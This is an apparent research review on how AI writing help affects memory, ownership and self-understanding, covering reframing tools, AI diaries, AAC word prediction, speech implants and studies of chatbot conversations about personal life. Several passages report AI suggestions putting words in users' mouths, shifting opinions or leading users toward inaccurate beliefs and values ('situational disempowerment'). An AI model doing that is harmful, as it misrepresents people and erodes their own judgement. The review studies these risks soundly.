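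People's sense of ownership is easier to restore than their recall, so it is a poor guide to how much thinking they did. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions lowered people's sense of ownership by 0.85 to 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. Matching the suggestions to the writer's style restored 0.43 points, but people also used slightly more of the AI's text. Siri AI's imitation of a user's style might have the same effect. Other ways of restoring ownership give the person more to do. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes ways to get people to write more of their own instructions. Recall and ownership can also fall together. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used the AI remembered less and credited themselves with 45% of their code, compared with 81% for students without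 it.

### Does forgetting the essay mean understanding oneself less?

If the man lets an assistant write his diary for a month and can't quote a line of it afterwards, he doesn't necessarily understand the month less well. Many people who write their own diaries couldn't quote them either. Recall can suffer without a measurable loss of understanding. In Zhi's 30-minute task, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled about a third fewer documents than people without one, but they judged factual statements about the documents equally well, though eight statements are a crude test of comprehension.

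Unlike Zhi's participants, the man has memories of his own, so he can forget the assistant's account and still remember the kitchen. If the account was wrong, forgetting it may be good for him.

However, people who offload may keep the general idea and lose the details that would correct it. In *Offloading Information to an External Store*, people studied lists of words related to a word that wasn't on the list. Those who expected that they would still have their written lists recalled fewer of the listed words and were more likely to falsely recall the missing one. The man could misremember a quarrel in the same way.

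The best evidence that understanding can suffer comes from experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun. People learned about a topic from an AI summary or a web search, then wrote advice for someone else. Dolan reports that even when both groups received the same facts, people who had read the summaries made less effort and wrote shorter, less original advice, which readers found less helpful. Giving advice is closer to self-understanding than quoting is, because it requires people to select and connect what they know. The man might never have connected the sofa with the remark if he hadn't struggled to write about both. If an assistant makes the connection for him, he may accept it without being able to do much with it.

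But handing over part of the work might also leave him more attention for the rest. In 2015, Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people learned a new list of words better if they had first saved the previous one on a computer. In Popular Science's *How documenting everything changes your brain*, Risko similarly said that offloading can free people from interference by nonessential information. An assistant that keeps the dates straight and fixes the spelling could leave the man free to think about why the remark bothered him.

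In Zhi's 30-minute task, people who had the chatbot for the first ten minutes then had 20 minutes to think alone, the same as people who got it last. Yet they produced hardly any more arguments of their own than people who did the whole task in ten minutes. Already having an answer may have made further thought seem unnecessary, as Nguyen's account of clarity would predict.

It therefore matters which part of the work the man hands over. If he lets an assistant record events, he may forget details, but he can look them up. If he also lets it explain his moods, he gets less practice at explaining them himself, and no stored text can make up for that. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. If that applies to explaining moods as well as to working with fractions, he may come to think he needs the assistant's explanations without ever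 testing whether he does.

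## Interview and journaling studies of AI reframing

Cognitive therapists try to teach people to question their own explanations, so that they eventually no longer need a therapist. In cognitive reframing, also called cognitive restructuring, a person writes down a troubling thought, the situation that prompted it and the emotion it brings. The person then looks for errors in the thought, such as mind reading or predicting the worst, and writes a more balanced one. The technique is central to the therapy that Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, and there is good evidence that it helps with anxiety and depression.

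Suppose the man told a therapist, "My sister thinks I'm a failure." The therapist might ask what she actually said, and what else she did during those four days. He might end up with "She made a rude remark about my flat, and I don't know what she thinks of my life." This is less bleak than his first thought, though not cheerful, and he could find out more by asking her. If she had called him a failure, there would be no distortion to correct, and a good therapist would help him deal with what she said.

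People can do expressive writing without a therapist. In 1986, James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall had students write for 15 minutes on four evenings, some about a trauma and others about trivial subjects. Students who wrote about both the facts of the trauma and their feelings felt worse immediately afterwards but visited the student health centre less often in the following months. Later studies have found a small average benefit. The usual explanation, which *AI-Mediated Self* repeats, is that writing helps people turn their emotional reactions into a coherent account. Pennebaker found that people whose health improved tended to use more words like "because" and "realise" as the sessions went on.

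Writing may help even when the account isn't about the writer's own life. In a 1996 experiment by Melanie Greenberg and colleagues, women who wrote about an imagined trauma also saw a doctor less often afterwards than women who wrote about trivial things. They still composed the accounts themselves, though, and if composing is what helps, an assistant that supplies a finished account may take away the benefit.

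### Reading a kinder version of one's own story

Yang and colleagues combined the two practices. In the summer of 2024, their 28 participants wrote for 10 to 15 minutes about something stressful in their lives, following a prompt adapted from Pennebaker's. They rated their feelings and their text, read a first-person rewrite of it by GPT-4o, and rated their feelings again, along with the rewrite.

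| Measure | Average change | People who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 17 of 28 |
| Positive feelings (1 to 5) | +0.05 | 9 of 28 |
| Intensity of the main emotion (1 to 10) | −1.39 | 21 of 28 |
| Text represents my aspired self (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |
| Text represents my current self (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| Text is my own writing (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |

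On average, then, people felt less bad after reading a text that they thought described them less well.

The relief is hard to attribute to the rewrite. The researchers had prompted people to "really let go" and explore their deepest feelings, so participants were probably most upset when they gave the first ratings, and some would have calmed down within minutes anyway. A comparison group that reread its own writing would have shown how much the rewrite added. The changes in fit partly reflect the instructions, because the model's last prompt was to make the text "more positive, motivating". A lower ownership score may only mean that people answered accurately, since the researchers asked whether they identified the text as their own writing, and GPT-4o had written it.

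The interviews are more informative. Yang and colleagues describe three ways people understood the voice in the rewrite. Some experienced it as a mirror that reflected their own thoughts in clearer words. One was pleased that the rewrite said "often" about a feeling, because a flat "I don't" would have been too absolute. Another woman read the word "beneficial" in a passage about a past relationship and began to think about the relationship in a new way. Her self-understanding may have changed, though nobody asked her later whether the change had lasted.

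Other people heard another self in the rewrite, which could be inspiring, like a more positive version of themselves giving advice, but could also make them feel inadequate. One participant said the positivity made "my dark side seem even darker". When the rewrite set out plans in the first person, the woman who had liked "beneficial" wanted to ask, "Why are you trying to be me?" Her two reactions suggest that the categories describe passages better than they describe people.

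Still others treated the AI as a social actor and judged its advice as they would an outsider's. One compared it to a friend who looks on the bright side when you only want to rant, which can feel patronising. Another would have listened to a trusted person but didn't care what an AI thought, "because it doesn't think".

Participants could also mark up and edit the rewrites. One objected to "I commit" because committing is hard, and another corrected a passage the model had misread. A woman who had written about worrying until the last moment complained that the AI had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". The most serious objection came from a man whose visa status kept him from visiting his family. He read in the rewrite that he could find ways to stay connected and supported, and he called this "empty talk". His problem was the visa, and his thinking about it was not distorted.

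Some people wanted a choice of rewrites. The woman who had asked why the AI was trying to be her said she would reject a single prescribed solution but be more open to several. Yang and colleagues suggest offering versions that vary in optimism. If the man with the sister saw "I was tired and she was tactless" next to "I'm learning what I need from family", he would at least notice that the second was only one way to describe the visit. But the versions could still share an assumption, such as that the visit went badly.

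The study consisted of a single session, and nearly all the participants were graduate students, who write a lot and may care more than most people about wording. None reported a current mental health diagnosis. People in serious distress might welcome a simpler story or be hurt more by an unrealistic one.

### How strong is the evidence of benefit?

*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) tested a reframing tool on the website of the charity Mental Health America. Visitors described a negative thought and the situation behind it. A language model then ranked 13 "thinking traps" by how likely each was to appear in the thought and suggested three reframes, which people could edit, replace or ignore. Users therefore had more to do than they did with Yang's tool.

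Of the 1,922 people in the main analysis, 67.6% said their emotion was less intense afterwards, 24.6% reported no change and 7.8% felt worse. About two thirds said the reframe had helped them and that they had learned how to deal with future negative thoughts. But 64% of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part dropped out before the final survey, and those who disliked the tool were probably more likely to leave. People also tend to visit such a site when they feel bad, so some would soon have felt better without it.

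People who started out most upset reported a larger drop in emotional intensity than the others (2.13 points compared with 0.95), perhaps because their distress had more room to fall. Yet they believed their reframes less (3.65 compared with 3.98 on a five-point scale) and said they had learned less. A fall in distress is therefore poor evidence that someone has accepted a new interpretation.

Sharma and colleagues ran several randomised comparisons, but only between versions of the tool, so nobody was assigned to a paper worksheet or to no help at all. Letting people ask for further suggestions, such as more practical or more supportive ones, increased the average drop in intensity from 1.77 to 2.19 points, but did not make people believe their reframes more or report learning more. The researchers warn that taking away the "productive struggle" would probably be unproductive. They suggest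 checking whether users later catch and reframe negative thoughts by themselves, which a single-use study couldn't do.

In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4's reframes with those of trained people in four studies with 3,740 participants. GPT-4's reframes got higher ratings, both for invented situations and in live exchanges, where the person with the problem gave the rating. People who were paid for better reframes spent longer on them, but GPT-4's were still rated higher. Telling participants that a reframe came from an AI lowered its ratings, though they remained above those for human reframes. An earlier version, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, attributes part of the gap to the complexity of the language.

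These results show that GPT-4 is good at writing reframes for other people. For self-authorship, it is more important to compare its reframes with what people would write about their own situation, given a few good questions and enough time. People might rate their own version lower and still benefit more from it.

The strongest evidence that AI can relieve distress comes from a trial of a chatbot rather than a rewriting tool. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety improved more after four weeks with the team's chatbot, Therabot, than people on a waiting list. A waiting list controls for natural recovery but not for the effects of attention and of expecting to improve.

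Several newer tools require more of the user. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) describes a chatbot that leads people through a structured reappraisal. It reports less negative emotion and more clarity, but also problems with the AI's tone and with how many questions it should ask. The tool in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) has instructions almost opposite to those in Yang's study. The AI should ask one question at a time, never tell people what to believe, and help them write the balanced thought themselves. Under these instructions, which define a reframe as "a more complete thought that still respects the difficult parts", the man with the visa problem could have kept his complaint.

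In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote about gratitude with one of two kinds of AI help. Their life satisfaction, gratitude and positive feelings rose, but so did their negative feelings. Pennebaker's students also felt worse just after writing. An exercise can therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers someone's mood for an hour. We also can't infer how a person will feel in a month from their relief straight after reading a rewrite.

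### Diaries and ready-made selves

Taewan Kim and colleagues (2024) had 24 people keep a diary for ten days using DiaryMate, a tool in which a language model proposed sentences. Participants used the varied suggestions to look at their experiences from different angles, but they also relied on the model too much and often preferred its emotional expressions to their own. If the man accepted such suggestions every evening, his diary might say "hurt" where he would have written "off", and he would read "hurt" when he consulted it a year later.

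Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) went further in *InnerPond* and had an AI describe parts of people's personalities. Their 17 participants in South Korea, aged 21 to 37, were each choosing between two careers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a survey about their personality, values and options to generate a set of "selves" with names such as "Myself, Fearing Uncertainty", shown as lotus leaves on a pond. During a two-hour session, participants could edit or delete the selves, talk to them, and have them talk to one another.

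Nine participants kept every self the AI had proposed, and the others removed only one or two. Twelve added selves of their own. A woman considering an academic career objected to "Myself, Longing for the Prestige of Professorship" because she only thought of it as an honourable job. Another participant said "This is not me" and deleted a self that was anxious about success.

Some selves that seemed wrong at first turned out to be useful. One woman didn't think socialising drained her, but seeing that self listed with the others made her consider it. A man first rejected "Myself, Lacking Expertise", then decided after talking to it that he might have had an anxiety he had been too busy to notice. He may have discovered something about himself, or the AI may have worn him down, since the researchers had designed the selves to stay in character. Asking what expertise the two careers require,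 and whether he has it, would tell him whether the worry was justified but not whether he had felt it all along.

Two weeks later, Jeon and colleagues interviewed all but one of the participants again. One had realised that some past job applications came from anxiety rather than from wanting the job, which explained the earlier struggle. Another had noticed a habit of avoiding other people's judgement and now wanted to face it. These changes in self-understanding outlasted the session. But the participants had also spent two hours in a dimly lit room with meditative music, answering a researcher's questions about themselves, and that alone might have caused the changes. Jeon and colleagues warn that people may accept unfamiliar descriptions without enough thought, and that adolescents and people with mental health problems may be especially susceptible.

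### Taking advice but not wording

Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to deal with someone in their lives. In close relationships, they mostly wanted AI's analysis and ideas and preferred to write messages themselves. One said she took "the general direction from AI" but adjusted the wording because it wasn't precise enough.

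Many participants said the analysis calmed them and made the situation clearer. One participant, Coco, had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and felt that her parents blamed her. The AI suggested they were worried about her. She later told them how she felt. They were understanding, and she now tells them more. Richard, who is blind, thought his parents had kept him from his grandfather's funeral because he was a burden. The AI suggested they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd. He later became closer to them.

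In both cases, the AI guessed at people's motives from only one side of the story. Coco then talked to her parents, which gave her a chance to check the guess. If Richard's parents really had found it inconvenient to take him, a kind explanation could have led him to drop a justified complaint. A few participants similarly worried that advice to avoid conflict might conceal deeper problems in a relationship.

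Coco also felt that she communicated well with AI's help but poorly without it, and asked, "is that really me?" She wondered whether people would accept her if she stopped using it. Others worried about becoming dependent on AI or sounding like everyone else who uses the same assistant.

Several said they had learned from it. One man said he could now handle similar situations alone. A teacher had noticed that the AI's replies usually began with empathy, then gave reasons, then made suggestions, and she had started talking to people in much the same way. Those who thought AI had improved their relationships also tended to use it less over time, while those who saw little effect kept using it. This pattern would fit the first group having acquired a skill, the opposite of the loss that researchers who study offloading warn about. But they may also have used it less because the quarrel was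 over, and Wan and Hwang did not test how well anyone communicated before or after.

### What researchers measure

The 102 papers reviewed in *AI-Mediated Self* mostly address other questions. The review distinguishes six ways of thinking about the self, and a paper can use more than one. The most common, in 59 papers, treats the self as a set of psychological needs and abilities, such as confidence. The least common, in 30, treats it as a life story. The scales the review lists cover things like mood, confidence, authenticity, ownership and trust. None measures how a person explains a particular event, so a study could use any of them and miss whether someone blames the sofa or the sister.

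Concern about harm is widespread, with 72 papers warning of risks to people's autonomy and 62 warning of risks to identity, authorship or self-perception. But the reviewers found these warnings mainly in discussion sections, where researchers say what might go wrong, so the numbers reflect worries more than observed harms.

Some of the papers do report effects. In one by Fitzsimons and colleagues, American teenagers found the college application essays they wrote with a language model less personally meaningful than their own, but they thought the AI essays were better and felt less sure of their abilities. Kollerup and colleagues found that chatbots designed to encourage reflection about health raised people's confidence but also led them to overestimate how well they could diagnose themselves, a problem that a questionnaire about confidence alone would have missed.

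The review covers only 15 outlets in human-computer interaction, so it leaves out most psychotherapy research, where long follow-ups are more common. Nearly 70% of its papers date from 2024 or 2025, so there has been little time for long studies of language models.

### Is it bad if the text feels foreign?

Ownership fell by 1.93 points, the largest change on any of Yang's five-point scales, and Yang and colleagues treat this as a problem. People have to fit a new perspective into their own story before it can help them, and a good reframe won't help someone who dismisses it as a machine's opinion. The researchers suggest that designers let users shape the rewrite and match it to each user's tone.

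But feeling that a text is foreign also gives people a reason to check it. Yang's participants found overstatements, misreadings and missing details in their rewrites, whereas most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the slanted suggestions were balanced. The comparison is loose because Yang and colleagues asked everyone to mark up the text and explain their edits, which would make anyone more critical. If the foreign feeling does help, though, imitating the user's tone would remove that reason to check without making the content more accurate.

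A person can also give a rewrite a low ownership score and still use it to form a view of their own. The man could reject every phrase of a rewrite but conclude from it, for good reasons, that he had been more tired than insulted. That would be better for his self-authorship than giving the highest score to a text that sounded just like him without asking whether it was true.

The protection may also fade once he forgets which words came from the AI. An app could guard against this by keeping his original message next to the rewrite and labeling each.

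Some people find it unpleasant to read text that feels foreign to them. The participant whose dark side seemed darker was sceptical without a warning, and got little comfort. The difficulty was less that a machine had written the text than that the text described someone the participant couldn't be at the time.

Several of Yang's participants suggested, as a remedy, that the AI speak as somebody else. One said that encouragement such as "You've come this far" would be easier to accept than the same thought in the first person. The reader would then have a speaker to disagree with, as when a friend says "you sound hurt".

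## Evidence from people who rely on word completion to speak

Most people can say "I've been off since my sister's visit" in three seconds. Someone who types with their eyes at four words a minute needs nearly two minutes, and by then the other people in the conversation may have changed the subject.

Many people who type to speak have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away speech and movement but often leaves eye movement intact. Their devices, like picture boards and signing, are forms of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) put ordinary speech at over 150 words a minute and the slowest text devices at about two.

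People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may move well enough but be unable to find the word they want. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with 11 of them in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*. One woman wanted to mention her nephew's kindergarten graduation and kept repeating "grad" until somebody said, "Oh, you mean graduation." If her listeners had waited for her to finish, she would not have been able to tell the story. Relational theorists of autonomy have this kind of help in mind when they argue that people govern themselves partly through others.

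Users need more than speed. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes agency in conversation as the ability to "participate on time, retain authorship, and remain recognizable as oneself". A device that improves one of these can make another worse.

### Sentences from initials

*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan et al., 2024) reports tests of a system called SpeakFaster, in which users type only the first letter of each word. Given "ishpitb" and the conversation so far, a language model offers up to five sentences, such as "I saw him play in the bedroom", and the device speaks the one the user picks. If none is right, users can spell out a word to narrow the choices, or click a wrong word to see others with the same first letter. They can also spell out every word, which lets them produce any sentence.

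Two men with ALS who typed with their eyes every day tried it.

| Words per minute | Usual eye-gaze keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|
| First man, copying a script | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man, his own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The first man's gain on his own replies could be due to chance. The second man's usual speed was measured over six months of daily life and his SpeakFaster speed over 27 phrases in test conversations, so the situations differed as well as the software. Nineteen people without disabilities, typing on a phone, gained no speed overall. They pressed far fewer keys but spent the time they saved reading suggestions.

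Cai and colleagues report word error rates only for those 19 people, and only for scripted text. People typing with one finger had an error rate of 2.5% with SpeakFaster and 1.6% on an ordinary keyboard. For the rest, the rates were 2.9% and 4.0%. Neither difference was reliable. Measuring an error rate requires a known correct text, and there isn't one for a person's own reply. For two thirds of his own replies, the first man accepted a sentence suggested from initials alone, but we can't tell from this whether it was the one he had in mind.

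Suppose a user means "I feel hurt" and types the initials "ifh", which also fit "I feel happy" and "I feel horrible". If "hurt" isn't on the list, the user has to open the word, spell more of it at three and a half to five seconds a keystroke, and then read a new list. They might well settle for "horrible". Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer predictions as they tire, so the model would write the most for the users with the least strength to correct its sentences.

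### What users want, and where they feel misrepresented

Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, had 12 AAC users try a language model that extended short replies, answered questions about the user's life and phrased requests for help. In one example, the other person asks "Hey, how is it going?" and the user types "OK". The model's suggestions included "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". The second is more polite, but the user had not said he was doing well.

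Participants thought suggested phrases could save them time and effort, and they wanted the phrases to match their own style. Borgula (2023) reports in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities* that participants found the replies could be too formal and lose their personality. Valencia told Borgula that users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) "really take pride in the authorship of their words". Participants also worried about where a system that knew their medical history would store it.

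People accept less control when they have little time to get a remark in. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues gave five AAC users four tools for getting a joke into a conversation. One tool wrote the whole joke unprompted, and two participants liked it best because it was simple. When a researcher asked one of them about pineapple on pizza, she let the AI reply that it was like "a funky dance party in your mouth". Asked how well the AI matched her intentions, she said, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." Another participant asked the same tool for new jokes at least 24 times, used three of them after editing, and otherwise typed their own.

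Tobias Weinberg, who led that study, himself types to speak, and he next tried a model trained on his own words. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he saved seven months of face-to-face messages, trained GPT-4.1-mini on most of them, and typed with its suggestions for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, often taking a single word. On average he rated his control over his voice at 3.94 out of 5.

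The model picked up his Argentine slang and his mixing of Spanish and English, but it also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics. He had sworn less and avoided dark jokes while the app was recording him, and the team then filtered out 269 offensive messages, so the model learned from language that was tamer than his friends are used to. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

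In 114 of the 153 messages he accepted every word the model offered, which Weinberg and colleagues take as a sign that it matched what he meant to say. But when he was describing a study, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he hadn't intended to say but kept because it was accurate. He also noticed that the model's suggestions pulled conversations towards familiar patterns. He is only one user, and he types about 31 words a minute on a full keyboard, so he could reject a suggestion by continuing to type. Rejecting suggestions takes much more effort for someone who types with their eyes.

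### Implants that read attempted speech

With a speech implant, the person presses no keys at all. Electrodes record activity in brain areas that control speech while the person tries to talk, and software estimates which sounds they are attempting. A language model then helps to turn the sounds into words. In simplified form, the software chooses the sentence with the highest score:

score = log P(signals | sentence) + w × log P(sentence)

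The first term measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals, the second measures how probable it is as English, and w sets how much the second term counts. Clear signals decide the outcome, but when the signals are weak, a common sentence can score higher than the one the person attempted. A man who tries to say that he felt "crowded" during his sister's visit might see "proud" instead. Because the sentence is still fluent, a listener would have no reason to question it.

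In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman with ALS had used an implant to produce 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5% of words correct for a man with ALS, who went on to use his implant for more than 248 hours of conversation. He saw the words on a screen before the computer read them out, so he had a chance to catch mistakes. For text devices in general, Frisch and colleagues suggest that software give the language model less weight when the user is making many corrections.

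Implants may also pick up words the person doesn't want to say. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded, with up to 74% accuracy, sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. To protect private thoughts, the researchers tested a method that kept the decoder locked until the person thought of a password.

### Facilitated communication

Long before language models, facilitated communication produced fluent sentences for people who couldn't speak. In this method, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points at letters. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen brought it to the United States around 1990. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* recounts how the method seemed to reveal unsuspected abilities in people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities. A court let a girl with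 cerebral palsy leave her institution to go to school after she apparently typed that she wanted to. In the United States, some typed messages contained accusations of sexual abuse, and courts needed to know who had written them.

Researchers found out by giving the disabled person and the facilitator different information. In a typical test, each sees a picture the other can't see, and the disabled person is asked to type the name of their own picture with the facilitator's help.

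| Disabled person sees | Facilitator sees | Typed if the disabled person is the author | Typed if the facilitator is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Key | Key |
| Key | Cup | Key | Cup |
| Key | Nothing | Key | A guess |

In 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues ran such an experiment, called a message-passing test, with 12 people and their facilitators at a centre in New York State. Nobody typed the name of a picture that only the disabled person had seen, and when the two saw different pictures, the typed word was often the name of the facilitator's picture. *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that in blinded tests the words are overwhelmingly the facilitator's. Professional bodies, including the American Psychological Association, advise against the method or prohibit it.

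Defenders replied that disabled people may be anxious during a test or have trouble finding words. These problems could explain why someone fails to type "key", but not why he types "cup" instead.

Some researchers still dispute the conclusion. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* studied people who point at a letterboard that an assistant holds. They usually looked at a letter before pointing to it, and the paper argues that they were too fast and accurate to be following the assistant's cues. This is evidence that they took an active part, but the assistant could see the board and hear the questions, so a message-passing test would be more direct. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of the styles of both the disabled person and the facilitator in facilitated texts, but concedes that this doesn't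 settle whose content the texts express. For example, a person could affect the phrasing of an accusation without having made it.

### Why sincere helpers did not notice

Most facilitators meant well. Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, facilitated messages in which a teenage girl appeared to accuse her family of sexual abuse, and the authorities took the girl from her home. When Howard Shane showed Boynton and the girl different pictures, the answers matched what Boynton had seen. She accepted the result, gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

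Psychologists explain such cases by the ideomotor effect, in which people make small movements without intending them or feeling that they caused them, as with a Ouija board. In experiments by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, volunteers rested their fingers on a partner's and tried to sense the partner's answers to questions. The partner worked for the researchers and couldn't hear the questions, but the volunteers still answered most of the easy ones correctly and attributed the answers partly to the partner.

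In ordinary use, facilitators had little chance to discover the mistake. They usually knew the question and often the answer, so a sensible reply seemed to confirm that the method worked. An unexpected message seemed to confirm it too, because they didn't remember thinking of it. They could also feel the person's hand moving in theirs, and many cared deeply about that person. People who write with AI often make the opposite mistake and remember the AI's idea as their own.

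### Telling support from substitution

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models resemble facilitated communication. They had ChatGPT answer a friend's remarks about rain and a pub crawl, and the chat sounded natural even though no user had given any input. They then gave it a short profile of someone who likes Marvel Comics and lives in Mansfield. If a carer writes such a profile, the person's speech device may express the carer's idea of them.

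SpeakFaster is much less like this, because its user supplies the initials and picks the sentence. It supports him as long as he can reject a suggestion without losing his turn in the conversation. Designers can make rejecting suggestions easier by offering single words as well as sentences, leaving the typed letters in place, and letting the user signal the other person to wait.

The user also has to be able to confirm what a sentence means. This can be difficult for people with aphasia, and some of those Mao and colleagues interviewed could read only a few words or phrases. Spoken playback, pictures and yes-or-no questions can help. Lingraphica, which makes communication devices, tested an app that suggests AI-generated replies. It screened the 13 participants for strong comprehension and reading, so the results are weak evidence about people who would find the replies hardest to check.

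Some errors in a message become obvious when someone acts on it. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a language model that corrected text people typed by blinking, and the test messages included a request to change body position. If the software gets such a request wrong, the patient knows as soon as the carer does the wrong thing. But everyone may believe a message in which the software wrongly makes him say that he feels low because of his sister.

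Children may not have a finished thought to check a model's suggestion against. Griffiths and colleagues describe a speech therapist asking a child about a photograph, "How were you feeling that day?" The child selected "Nervous" on the device. A model could have produced a whole paragraph about the day, but the child might then have missed the chance to work out what the feeling was. Children learn to tell their own story partly through such conversations, so a model that answers for them could keep them from developing that ability, as well as getting a sentence wrong.

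Finally, someone must be able to test whether the words come from the user or the software. The user could watch a short film alone and then describe it through the device to someone who hasn't seen it, with no information about the film available to the software. Correct details that the software couldn't have guessed must come from the user. Researchers could also feed the device random keystrokes. If it still produces a convincing account of the user's weekend, then how convincing its other accounts are isn't good evidence that the user wrote them.

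Such tests could be insulting if every disabled speaker had to pass one before anyone listened. AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap* distinguishes the worry that a model may invent content from users' own worry that others will unfairly doubt their authorship. Testing the device before it goes on sale would put most of the burden on the manufacturer. Testing an individual speaker makes sense when a lot depends on one message, such as an accusation or consent to surgery, and the person can't confirm it another way.

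A message can pass all of these checks and still be influenced by the model. The woman who let the AI joke about pizza could have refused the joke and knew what it meant. People in the autocomplete experiments could also reject suggestions, and their opinions shifted anyway. The checks establish that a person meant to say something, but not what they would have said with more time.

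## Records of real conversations with assistants

One in ten American adults gets emotional support from a chatbot, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Among adults under 30, the figure is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, but this includes people who use it only for amusement. More usefully, 53% of that 27% (about 14% of adult internet users) said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. About a fifth of the 27% had used it to explore their identity and self-worth, and 35% said it sometimes agreed with them too much.

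Companies count messages or conversations instead of people, and get much smaller shares than surveys do. A survey would count someone who asks for fifty recipes and one opinion about his sister among the people who discuss relationships with an assistant, but only one of his 51 messages would count in a company's logs. A 2025 OpenAI study found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 48 million a day.

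The share may have grown since. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025 as the personal share rose, though a personal message needn't be about feelings. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. "Expressing" covers only messages in which people state views or feelings without wanting information or action. A request to draft a text to one's sister would count as "doing", so the size of the "expressing" group is a poor measure of how often assistants handle people's feelings.

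*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sorts conversations by what people want. In about 639,000 conversations from March and April, each with a different user, roughly 6% of people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12% of these requests, or 0.7% of all the conversations, were about relationships.

### Situational disempowerment

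The largest study of what can go wrong in such conversations also comes largely from Anthropic, where two of its four authors worked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. (This is a different Sharma from the one who tested the reframing tool.)

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgements are not true to his values, or his actions conflict with those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves him in any of these directions.

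If the assistant convinces the man that his sister despises him, when she was only joking, it has distorted a belief. If he cares more about being close to her than about who was right, and the assistant gets him to judge her by how well she respects his boundaries, his judgment of her rests on a value he doesn't hold. He might also understand what happened on the visit and know that he wants peace, but be in a hurry and send a stiff message that the assistant drafted. Then only his action is wrong by his own standards.

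The definition concerns what happens to a person, not what he is able to do. In Sharma's view, people who have forgotten how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS are disempowered only if they needed that skill to see their situation accurately, judge it or act on their values. Working out why one feels off seems to be such a skill. Relying on someone else's judgement isn't disempowering in itself, so narrative deference to a chatbot would count only if it had one of the three results.

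This definition works best for someone who already has a view he could be led away from. The man may not have decided whether he cares more about being honest with his sister or about keeping the peace, in which case he has no settled value to compare his judgement with. The definition also leaves out how he reached his conclusion. If the assistant tells him the remark was unkind, and it was, he ends up with a true belief that may fit his values. He would not count as disempowered, even though the assistant did all the judging.

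Researchers can't determine a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have these effects. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about his illness. The doctor always has the potential to disempower the patient, even if a good doctor does no harm with it. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who regretted following the advice or who had acted on a false belief.

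### Rating conversations that nobody reads

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had software read the conversations instead of people. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential and described what the user and the assistant had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The phrases in these summaries illustrate what users said but may not be anyone's exact words. While developing the method, the researchers also noticed that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

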